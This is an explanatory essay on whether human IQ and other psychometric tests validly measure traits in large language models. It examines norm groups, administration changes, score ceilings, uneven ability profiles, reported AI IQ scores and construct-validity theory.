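# Whether human intelligence tests and other psychometric tests are valid for AI systems

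## What a test score means when the test taker is a person

Psychologists use psychometric tests, which are sets of questions or tasks, to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, word knowledge or conscientiousness. Schools, clinics and courts use the scores to make decisions about people. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and report the results as they would for people, in IQ points, percentiles and profiles of strong and weak abilities. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of testing machines this way to a program Evans wrote in 1964 that could solve parts of intelligence tests. By the early 2000s, some researchers spoke of "psychometric AI", the pursuit of systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability.

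Researchers disagree about what an AI system's score on a human test means. A person's score has meaning because of extensive earlier work with other people, most of which isn't visible in the score itself. One test is enough to show what that work involves.

### From a construct to a set of items

Test makers start from a construct, the attribute they want to measure and have to infer from answers. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) introduced the HeiQ, a German test whose construct is fluid reasoning, the ability to identify rules or patterns in novel situations without prior knowledge or habits to rely on.

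An item is a single question or task on a test. Each HeiQ item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right cell empty, and the test taker picks the missing figure from a handful of options. Pallentin and colleagues built 48 items from eight rules. Under one rule, the third figure in a row is the sum of the first two, and under another, it keeps only the elements they share. In a practice item, two shapes combine along the row while a black dot rotates by 90 degrees at each step, and the test taker has to find both patterns. Half the items combine two rules and half combine three. Every rule appears in 15 items, so that being good at just one doesn't help anyone much.

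In many matrix tests, the correct option shares more features with the other options than any wrong option does, so a person can find it by counting recurring features, without looking at the grid or working out its rules. According to earlier research that Pallentin and colleagues cite, counting identifies the answer to about half the items in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the best-known test of this type, and 75% of those in the Wiener Matrizen-Test. The HeiQ's designers prevented this by making each feature occur equally often among the options and having each wrong option get a different combination of rules right and wrong. They blocked the shortcuts they knew people take, but had no reason to think about shortcuts that another kind of test taker might use.

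### The trial sample, the raw score and its reliability

Pallentin and colleagues then tried the items on people. After they removed those who had clicked through or taken very long breaks, 683 remained. Their average age was 26, 84% were university students, and nearly all lived in Germany. The raw score is the number of correct answers. It averaged 26.87 out of 48, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10.70. Participants solved 63% of the two-rule items and 49% of the three-rule items. Of those who tried the easiest item, 7% got it wrong, compared with 76% for the hardest.

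A raw score is only a count of correct answers. To read it as a measure of an ability, psychometricians add a statistical model in which an unobserved latent variable represents that ability. The more of the ability a person has, the more likely they are to answer each item correctly. Ye and colleagues call this a causal approach to measurement because it treats the ability as the cause of the answers. Pallentin and colleagues used the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, which assigns one ability value to each person and one difficulty value to each item. The model fitted acceptably, which supports adding the points into one total. A model that also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak solvers fitted better, but they preferred the simpler one. Good fit means that a single number summarises the answers well, but it doesn't establish that the number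 measures fluid reasoning.

Reliability is the consistency of the scores. One common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and rises as answers to different items correlate more strongly. For the HeiQ it was 0.93. When 204 participants retook the test an average of 87 days later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. The standard error of a single score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), which here is 10.70 × √(1 − 0.88), or about 3.7 points. Someone who scores 38 today could easily score 35 or 41 on another day.

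A test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so Pallentin and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures. Among 76 people who took both tests, HeiQ and Raven scores correlated at 0.81. HeiQ scores correlated at 0.73 with the reasoning part of a broader German test battery, but only at 0.43 with its knowledge part. People with higher scores had left school with better grades (an absolute correlation of 0.38, and 0.48 among those under 24). The link was much stronger for mathematics than for German, and there was no reliable link for art. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a test of reasoning, though the comparison with Raven's test rests on a small group.

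### From a raw score to an IQ

None of this yields an IQ yet. For that a tester needs a norm group, the sample of people whose results turn a raw score into a position. The modern "deviation IQ" is

IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − M) / S.

Here x is the person's raw score, and M and S are the norm group's mean and standard deviation. So z is how many standard deviations the person's score is above or below the norm group's mean.

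*A test-retest dataset for assessing long-term reliability of brain morphology* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that 61 students at Beijing Normal University solved an average of 26.9 of the 36 items on Raven's advanced test, with a limit of thirty minutes. The published norms for undergraduates had a mean of 22.17 and a standard deviation of 5.60, so z is 4.73 / 5.60, or 0.84, and the IQ is about 113. If scores follow a normal curve, that is better than about 80% of the norm group. If the 61 students were themselves the norm group, the same average would give an IQ of exactly 100. Compared with the general population instead of undergraduates, the students' IQ would presumably be higher than 113.

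An IQ is a position in the distribution of people's scores. Unlike a weight in kilograms, it is not an amount of anything.

Publishers of the major tests therefore spend heavily on norm groups. For the WAIS-5, the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the sample closely matched the census in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. The Full Scale IQ combines seven subtests, including Vocabulary, Matrix Reasoning and Digit Sequencing. It has a reliability of 0.97, which implies a standard error of measurement of about 2.6 IQ points.

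Norms also become outdated. Americans' raw scores rose for about a century, by roughly three IQ points per decade (the Flynn effect), so old norms inflate new test takers' IQs. US courts have corrected scores for this effect in death penalty cases, where a diagnosis of intellectual disability bars execution. Winter and colleagues found a rise of only 1.2 points per decade in the two comparison studies for the WAIS-5. So even among people, the same answers can produce different IQs depending on who was in the norm group and when they were tested.

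### The general factor and the CHC taxonomy

People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that summarises these positive correlations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy puts g at the top, eight to ten broad abilities beneath it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, calls it the most widely recognised taxonomy of its kind. Among the broad abilities, *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* defines fluid intelligence (Gf) as the ability to reason and solve novel problems independently of acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence (Gc) as the knowledge and skill gained through experience and schooling. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists induction under Gf and word knowledge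 under Gc, so a matrix item belongs to Gf and a vocabulary item to Gc. McGrew separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from theoretical g, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Horn regarded g as only a statistical abstraction. Carroll suspected that it had a biological basis but admitted that it might be a mathematical artifact.

### How a language model takes a test

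A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the preceding text. To test a model, a researcher puts the test item in a prompt, the input text, and scores the output. The software can take the most probable token at every step, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how varied the draws are. Random draws can produce different answers to the same question, so the tester has to decide how many answers to collect and how to combine them.

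The wording of the prompt also affects a model's score. Ye and colleagues point out that an instruction to reason step by step can improve results on reasoning tasks, and an instruction to play a role can shift the personality that a questionnaire measures. The test taker is therefore a model together with a prompt and software settings. An examiner testing a person reads fixed instructions from a manual, but no such manual is generally accepted for models. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

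Some parts of a human test have no obvious equivalent for an AI system. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the WAIS-IV, the previous Wechsler edition, by turning its items into text or image prompts. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. The study dropped Block Design, Coding and Cancellation, which require hands, so it could not include a score for processing speed.

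Models' scores can depend heavily on whether a problem is presented in words or pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales in two versions, one in plain English and one in pictures, using the same mathematical framework. Over successive generations, models came close to mastering the worded version, while their results on the pictures improved much more slowly. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards language in the models' architecture, but allow that limited visual training data might also explain it. Under either explanation, a low score on the picture version is poor evidence that a model is weak at algebra.

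Time limits and memory demands also differ for models. People spent about an hour on the HeiQ. For a model, the closest equivalent to a time limit is a cap on how much text it may generate before it answers. In Digit Span, a Wechsler memory task, a person hears a string of digits (up to nine in the WAIS-IV) once and has to remember it. A model can refer back to the string in its prompt while it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested models with up to 1,600 items to find their limits.

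Developers train models on vast amounts of public text, which may include test items and their answers. A model can then reproduce those answers from memory, and Ye and colleagues warn that such contamination inflates scores. People benefit from practice too, but a fluid reasoning test depends on the problems being new, and testers often cannot check whether a problem was in a model's training data. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data that cannot have been in their training data.

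### Three claims that a score can support

Suppose a German student and a language model each answer 38 of the 48 HeiQ items correctly. That puts the student about one standard deviation above the average of the trial sample. What can we conclude about the model?

The most modest conclusion is a performance claim: the model answers questions of this kind correctly about 79% of the time. Supporting this claim requires items that were not in the training data, a stated prompt and enough repeated runs to average out the randomness, but no evidence about people. It also requires caution in generalizing beyond the test items. NIST's 2026 report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. If the 48 items were a random draw from all possible items of the type, the margin of error on generalized accuracy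 would be about 11 or 12 percentage points either way.

A prediction claim goes further and uses the score to forecast how the model will do on other tasks. For people, Pallentin and colleagues have modest evidence of this sort: HeiQ scores accounted for 14% of the variation in school-leaving grades, and for 23% among those under 24. That correlation describes differences among people, so it doesn't carry over to the model. Testing the claim for models would require choosing an outcome that matters for them, such as success at writing software, and collecting both test scores and outcomes for many models, since one model can't show a correlation. Even if the model really can solve 79% of all matrix items, it could still be very bad at the work its buyer has in mind.

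The strongest reading is the same-trait claim, that the model has fluid reasoning, and as much of it as a person who scores 38. Successful prediction would not establish this. Suppose matrix scores predict very well how models do on other picture puzzles, but only because some models read images better than others. The prediction claim would then be true and the same-trait claim false, because the scores would reflect how well models read images, not how well they reason. Ruling this out would take evidence that the items measure the same thing in models as in people, such as evidence that equal ability leads to equal scores in both groups and that the model reaches its answers by finding the rules.

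The tester doesn't have to collect most of this evidence for the student, because the student resembles the 683 people in the trial sample and it is reasonable to assume that what held for them holds for one more. That assumption would be weaker for a 60-year-old farmer in another country, and a language model resembles nobody in the sample. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which AERA, APA and NCME (the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement) publish jointly, require separate support for each interpretation of a score. Reporting a model's result as an IQ ranks the model against people, and readers will naturally take the number as a claim that the test measures the same trait in the model as in people, even if the only evidence behind it is a count of correct answers.

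## IQ scores reported for AI systems and the norms behind them

In July 2026 the website Tracking AI, which gives IQ-style puzzles to AI models and ranks them, listed several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 136 on a test whose questions it doesn't publish. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) that no model had passed 130 on that test before. Claude 5 Fable came next with 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus scored between about 117 and 123.

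On the deviation scale, 136 is 36 points above the mean, so z = 36 / 15 = 2.4. On a normal curve, 99.2% of people fall below that and about one in 122 reaches it. 凤凰网科技's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, has the obvious conclusion in its headline: GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99% of people. (The article also puts only 1% of people above 130. The normal curve gives 2.3%.)

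An IQ score of 136 converts arithmetically to the 99th percentile, but whether that percentile means anything for GPT-5.6 depends on whose scores set the scale and whether the model took the same test as those people.

### How Tracking AI arrives at a score

Tracking AI uses two sets of puzzles. One is the free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual patterns, each with several options (six in the worked example), and a 25-minute time limit. Correct answers earn one point each, wrong answers lose none, and the test reports an IQ between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway calls the score an indication of general cognitive abilities and warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

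Maxim Lott, who runs the site, explained his original method in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). ChatGPT-4 had failed the picture puzzles, but Lott noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly after misreading the image. So he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw them. ChatGPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 correct answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 85 on Mensa Norway's scale.

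Weaker models scored below the range of that scale, so Lott extended it. Near 85, each question is worth three IQ points, and he used the same rate for lower scores. With six options per puzzle, a program that picks letters at random gets 35 / 6, or about 5.8, right on average. That is 7.2 fewer than ChatGPT-4, which gives an IQ of 85 − 3 × 7.2, or about 63.5. Lott published this figure as the baseline and asked readers to keep it in mind. This matters because a model with an IQ of 64 on this scale may have got all its correct answers by guessing.

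After OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, Lott wrote a second set of puzzles and kept it offline in case models had seen the public ones in training, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The score of 136 came from this offline test. CryptoSlate's April 2025 article *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* says that the offline test had 100 questions and that each published score was the average of a model's seven latest runs, reported without a margin of error.

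### No norm group that includes the test taker

Calculating an IQ requires the mean and standard deviation of scores from people who took the test. The publisher of the WAIS-5, for example, tested 2,020 people. For the offline puzzles, the only reported link to human scores is indirect. According to SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, the puzzles' makers meant them to match the Mensa Norway test in difficulty, which would let Lott use the Mensa scale without testing anyone on the new items. CryptoSlate criticised Tracking AI for not explaining how it converts results to IQs.

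The scores give some reason to doubt that the two tests are interchangeable. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test, above 99% of people, and 116 on the offline test, above 86%. GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 offline, which is about what random guessing earns on Lott's version of the Mensa scale. Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97. The version of o1 Pro that reads images scored higher offline, with 97 compared with 86 on the public test. If the offline test were simply harder by a fixed amount, these gaps would be about the same size, but offline scores range from 31 points lower to 11 points higher. Leaked questions and random variation may each explain some of this, but without error margins nobody outside Tracking AI can tell how much.

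The size of an IQ point varies between tests. Mensa International, in *Getting your IQ tested FAQs*, calls the term "IQ score" poorly defined because a 132 on one test can equal a 148 on another. (Both are two standard deviations above the mean if the scales use standard deviations of 16 and 24.) On a scale with a standard deviation of 24, a 136 would be only at the 93rd percentile. Mensa therefore admits people by percentile, and it doesn't accept online tests.

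Even if Lott had given his offline puzzles to thousands of representative adults, using their scores to give an AI system a percentile would still be a problem, because a percentile locates a person within a group they belong to. When a psychologist learns that a woman is at the 99th percentile, he can draw on research about other people with that score, such as how they do at school, how stable their scores are, and what else they tend to be good at. GPT-5.6 is not part of that population, so he can't draw the same conclusions about it. Its percentile means only that 99 out of 100 people would have got fewer puzzles right. It isn't evidence that the result is unusual for an AI system, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and versions with vision all had the same score.

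Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that converting raw scores to IQs works when all the test takers are human, but that abilities may be distributed quite differently among AI systems. A rise from 50 to 55 could be a major advance for a model and still look trivial on the human scale. Norming the test on AI systems could address this by showing how each model compares with other AI systems. Chen objects that "IQ" would then have two meanings, which would undermine the comparison with people.

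A representative sample of AI systems is also hard to define. Someone would have to decide whether Sol and Terra count as two members or one, and whether a model that its developer has withdrawn still belongs. Norms for AI systems would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models went from 116 to 136 on the offline test in fifteen months. People would need almost seventy years to gain as much at the classic Flynn effect rate of three points per decade.

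Scores of this kind have nevertheless appeared in academic papers. Jaš (2025) used an outside aggregator's results on the Mensa Norway test and an offline test, and found that recent models often score in the "top decile of the human distribution". Chen cites that analysis as confirmation that newer systems do better on IQ tests, but acknowledges that overlap between training data and test content could explain the improvement.

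### The Wechsler test adapted for models

Researchers have also given AI systems professional tests, which have much better norms than web puzzles. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early informal attempt, in which a psychologist copied questions from the WAIS-III, an older Wechsler edition, into ChatGPT. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) were more systematic in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, giving WAIS-IV subtests to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

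The WAIS-IV groups its subtests into four indexes, each on the usual scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. All ten models took seven subtests from two of these indexes. For verbal comprehension, they explained how two words are alike, defined words, answered general knowledge questions, and reasoned about everyday situations. For working memory, they repeated and reordered digits, sorted mixed letters and numbers, and solved arithmetic problems.

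The six models that could process images also took four perceptual reasoning subtests: Matrix Reasoning (completing a pattern), Visual Puzzles (choosing the pieces that make up a figure), Figure Weights (balancing a scale) and Picture Completion (naming what is missing from a picture). As in their 2026 study, the researchers left out Block Design and the processing speed index. They replaced Block Design with Figure Weights, as the test's rules permit. No model received a Full Scale IQ because that score requires the processing speed index.

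Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and settled ambiguous ones together. The WAIS-IV compares each person with others of similar age, so the researchers had to pick an age group, and they chose the norms for 25 to 29. Nothing about a language model makes one age group more correct than another, but the choice affects the score. Older adults solve fewer matrix puzzles on average, so the same answers would have scored higher under the norms for 70-year-olds.

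These are the index scores of four of the models, with percentiles in brackets:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) |

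The other two models that took the picture subtests, Claude 3 Opus and a mid-sized Gemini 1.5, also scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 two years before GPT-5.6 did, but it earned that score by defining words and recalling facts. It scored at the 0.1st percentile on matrix puzzles, the kind of item Tracking AI uses.

Visual reasoning has improved greatly since then. In their 2026 paper, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave new picture puzzles to six successive Gemini models. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% on pattern completion and from 53% to 80% on spotting what is missing from an image. On algebra problems with pictures of scales, it rose from 31% to 97%, the same score Gemini 3.1 Pro got on the worded version. The 2024 scores are therefore out of date as evidence that models can't reason about images.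 It is unknown how many IQ points the improvement is worth, because the researchers scored the new puzzles as percentages and not against human norms.

### Changed administration

Norms apply to a test given the way the norm group took it. Wechsler examiners read from a script, which everyone in the norm group heard. In their 2024 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues kept as much of the script as they could. They removed the line that says a problem can be repeated only once, because models often responded with a request for the repetition instead of a solution. They kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models responded with statements that they were listening or that, as text-based assistants, they could not hear the numbers.

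Some of the changes helped the models, which could refer back to a question while they answered. Others probably hurt them. For example, examiners can ask a person to say more when a definition is vague, but the models got no follow-up questions. The net effect is unknown because the norm group never took the WAIS-IV in the form given to the models.

Tracking AI's tests give a rough measure of how much the format matters. In the April 2025 scores that CryptoSlate reported, o1 Pro had an IQ of 122 (93rd percentile) on the Mensa Norway test in its text version and 86 (18th percentile) in the version that reads images. The 86 is more comparable to human scores, because people see the puzzles as pictures. Anyone who describes a matrix in words has to choose which features to mention, and noticing those features is part of solving the puzzle.

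This pattern was general at the time. The ten highest scores in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a chart of Tracking AI's results from June 2025, all belonged to text-only models. A year later, the vision versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136, so wording that gives away part of the solution is no longer a likely explanation for that model's score. But the 25-minute limit still applies only to people, and a person's score comes from one sitting, while a model's is an average of seven.

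### Ceilings and floors

A test cannot distinguish among test takers who get every item right, or among those who get every item wrong. Wechsler items suit the range of human ability, and many of the models fell above or below that range.

All ten models in the 2024 study could repeat nine digits, the longest string in the forward part of Digit Span. Among people aged 25 to 29, 17.5% can do that too. A person with a good memory therefore gets the same result as a model that could repeat a string fifty times as long. The models did differ on longer strings. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues later used strings of up to 1,600 digits, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed a third of the items. Nine of the ten models also reached the maximum score of 19 on the general knowledge subtest, including Gemini Nano, which Google made small enough to run outside a data centre.

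Five of the six models that took Matrix Reasoning received a 1, the lowest possible score, on a scale where the average person gets 10 and the standard deviation is 3. A model that solves nothing and a model that solves a few easy puzzles can both receive a 1, so progress may not show until a model scores above that. Anthropic's models seemed to improve suddenly, from 1 (0.1st percentile) for Claude 3 Opus to 8 (25th percentile) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only the raw numbers of correct answers could show how sudden the improvement was.

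Some models have also reached the top of the public Mensa test's scale. In April 2026, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro tied at 145, the highest score on Mensa Norway's scale. Yet CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a 150 from Tracking AI's leaderboard and places the model above 99.96% of humans. If each correct answer added three points all the way up from 85, 33 correct answers would give 145 and a perfect 35 would give 151. The 150 may therefore be an extrapolation, like Lott's scores below 85. On a normal curve, only about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or higher, so a norm group the size of the WAIS-5's would probably contain at most one such person, which is far too few to set a norm.

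Harder items only postpone the problem if the scale still depends on people, because once no person can solve the items, there is no human distribution in which to place the model. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a proposal to have AI systems write the tests, with questions that human experts can't answer but whose answers they can easily check. Scores on such a test couldn't be IQs, because there would be no human scores to compare them with.

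### One number for an uneven profile

Gemini Nano scored 89 in verbal comprehension, which is the 23rd percentile. This index combines three subtest scores, which were 19 for general knowledge, 4 for vocabulary and 1 for explaining how two words are alike, an average of 8. A person with an index of 89 would typically have scored near 8 on each subtest, and a psychologist would describe that person as slightly below average with words. That description doesn't fit any of Gemini Nano's three subtest scores, one of which was in the top 0.1% and another in the bottom 0.1%.

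The same thing happens on a larger scale across the indexes. In all six models that took the picture subtests, verbal comprehension was between 64 and 89 points higher than perceptual reasoning. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that 0.2% of the norm group had a gap that large. For the gap between working memory and perceptual reasoning, which reached 100 points in two models, the figure was 0.1%. Gaps of 64 and 100 points get the same figure, so the published tables evidently stop there, and the models' profiles may be even rarer.

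The lack of a Full Scale IQ therefore mattered little. The simple average of GPT-4 Turbo's three indexes (which is not how Wechsler computes the total) is 112, the score of a moderately bright person. An employer could reasonably expect a person with that score to do decent work on most mental tasks, because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. The average doesn't describe GPT-4 Turbo's ability to recall facts, which was far better than 112, or to solve picture puzzles, which it did very poorly.

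Tracking AI's 136 isn't a composite score, but treating it as an IQ relies on the same regularity. Reporting the result of a single kind of puzzle as an IQ is defensible for people, because their matrix scores are a fair guide to their other abilities. That inference failed badly for the 2024 models. Newer models are probably less uneven, at least on Wechsler-like tasks. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 80% or more on each of the nine subtests, including those with pictures. But a tester can establish that a model's abilities are even only by testing many of them, not from a matrix score alone.

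### When a percentile is a sound performance claim

Someone who publishes these scores could accept all of the above and reply that they meant something narrower. "GPT-5.6 is at the 99th percentile" may mean only that it solves more of these puzzles than 99 people in 100 would. This claim compares the model's performance with people's, which doesn't require the model to be a member of the norm group. The comparison is also useful, since most readers don't know whether 25 out of 35 is a good result on a matrix test.

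The reply holds only if the percentile rests on a sound comparison. A representative sample of the population in question must have taken the same items in the same form as the model, or the tester must state how the two versions differed. The percentile needs new items and repeated runs, as any performance claim does, and the sample must include enough people at that level of the scale to show how rare the score is. The claim must also name the task, which "smarter than 99% of people" doesn't do.

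Some of the Wechsler results come close to meeting these conditions. On Figure Weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10, well away from the lowest and highest possible scores. This supports a modest claim that is more informative than an IQ, namely that the model, working from images and a typed instruction, did about as well at balancing scales as the median person in their late twenties.

GPT-5.6's score of 136 also meets several of the conditions. The questions are unpublished, the vision versions got the same score, and Tracking AI averages repeated runs. Human scores for comparison are still missing, but Lott could supply them by giving the offline puzzles to a representative sample of adults and publishing their raw scores next to the models'. If 136 is the 99th percentile, about eight in every thousand adults should do at least as well as GPT-5.6.

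## Construct validity and the argument that human traits do not transfer

Even with human scores for comparison, Lott wouldn't know whether his puzzles measure reasoning in GPT-5.6, as they presumably do in people. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the trait or ability the test is meant to assess. The problem is clearest with a test on which AI systems did badly.

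### A dementia test for chatbots

In *Age against the machine*, published in the medical journal BMJ in December 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) tested chatbots for dementia with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a set of short tasks that doctors give mostly to older adults. The tasks cover attention, memory, language, drawing and orientation, and a score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. They concluded that almost all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. Because earlier versions scored lower than later ones, they also concluded that chatbots decline with age, as people do.

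The authors were partly joking when they suggested that the six-point gap between two Gemini versions released less than a year apart might mean "rapidly progressing dementia". According to a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2024), they acknowledge the essential differences between brains and language models, but see the models' uniform failure on tasks requiring visual abstraction and executive function as a weakness that could limit their use in clinics.

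This was a reasonable description of how the models of 2024 performed. None of the five could connect the circles in the trail-making task or draw a clock with its hands at ten past eleven. But the diagnosis was not reasonable, because a score of 25 worries doctors when it suggests that a person used to score higher. ChatGPT-4 had not declined from a higher score. It did worse than ChatGPT-4o because it was an older, weaker model.

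Some items also meant something different for an AI system. The MoCA asks patients where they are, because a person who can't name the city may be disoriented. Claude replied that the place would depend on where the user was, and Dayan and colleagues compared this to the way dementia patients turn a question back on the doctor. But the answer is sensible for a program that runs in a data centre and has no information about which one.

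The MoCA's cut-off doesn't work equally well for all groups. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, a British study, tested members of ethnic minorities who had no cognitive impairment. Only 52.5% reached the MoCA's threshold for normality, compared with 96.5% on another dementia test, the RUDAS. People with less education or weaker English passed less often. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test* analysed results from a South African workplace, where about 31% of those tested failed to copy the cube and 19% put the clock's hands in the wrong place, two tasks that the chatbots also had trouble with.

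Few readers will believe that ChatGPT-4 had a cognitive impairment, but many seem willing to believe that GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99% of people. Both conclusions come from looking up an AI system's score in a table made for humans. Anyone who accepts one and rejects the other needs a reason, which they might find in psychologists' three main accounts of validity.

### Validity as fit with a network of laws

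The idea of construct validity comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests are simple to validate. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with it. But no single outcome can serve as the standard for an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to validate tests of such attributes.

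Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. The laws can connect constructs with each other, constructs with observable things, or observable things with each other. A test measures the construct if its scores behave as the network predicts.

They illustrate this with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anxiety would explain this, but so would academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. So the investigator collects more evidence. The scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers find the student and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate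 with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. Anxiety is now the better explanation, although another study could still overturn it.

For a model's matrix score to count as intelligence on this account, the scores of many models would have to show the pattern that theories of intelligence predict. They should correlate strongly with other reasoning tests and less strongly with tests of knowledge, as HeiQ scores do in people. Training that raises them should also improve other kinds of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl cite an earlier distinction between two kinds of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as his test score, the test may well measure intellectual ability, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of it. A developer could test this by training a model on thousands of matrix puzzles and checking whether it gets better at any other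 kind of reasoning.

The theory in the 1955 paper doesn't need to be restricted to people, although the paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute "of people", which appears to rule out AI systems. The same paper points out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, even though they can't measure the two in the same way. They treat them as one quantity because both have the same place in a well-supported theory.

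### Validity as a chain of inferences

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane moved the emphasis from the test to what people conclude from it. As Reynolds (2026) summarises their view in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of scores, so it makes no sense to call a test valid without naming the claim. Messick (1995) lists the evidence that can bear on such a claim, including the content of the items, the processes by which people answer them, the relations among items, the relations with outside variables and the consequences of using the scores. Kane (2013) asks that the interpretation be set out as an explicit chain of inferences and assumptions, and that more ambitious claims have more evidence. Strong evidence for one part of the chain doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

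A company that wants to use GPT-5.6 as a financial analyst because it scored 136 has to assume that the model would do as well on new puzzles of the same type, that its success comes from reasoning ability, that this ability extends to financial problems, and that the product works like the version Tracking AI tested. Repeated runs on unpublished puzzles support only the first assumption. More puzzles of the same type wouldn't help with the others, since "reasons well" and "solves three-by-three grids well" predict the same results on every grid and different results only on other tasks. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalisations.

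Reynolds adds that good evidence for each step of an argument may still not support its conclusion, because separate studies often use the same word for different things. One study of "legal reasoning" might test a model alone on legal questions with all the relevant text supplied, and another might test memos that lawyers have reviewed. The result of the first may not predict the result of the second. In a real example he gives, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up their sources, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

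This account is the most useful of the three for deciding what to do with a score, because it lets people accept a modest claim and reject an ambitious one based on the same test. It is less helpful about what "intelligence" means. Freiesleben (2026), whose objection Reynolds reports, argues that a list of inferences can't give a term like "reasoning" its meaning, so benchmarks of capabilities need a nomological network. Reynolds largely accepts this and limits his method to checking whether the steps connect.

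### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of existing validity theory as too complicated. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures are not part of the definition. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability, because reading ability doesn't affect shoe size. They therefore argue that validation research should study how an attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

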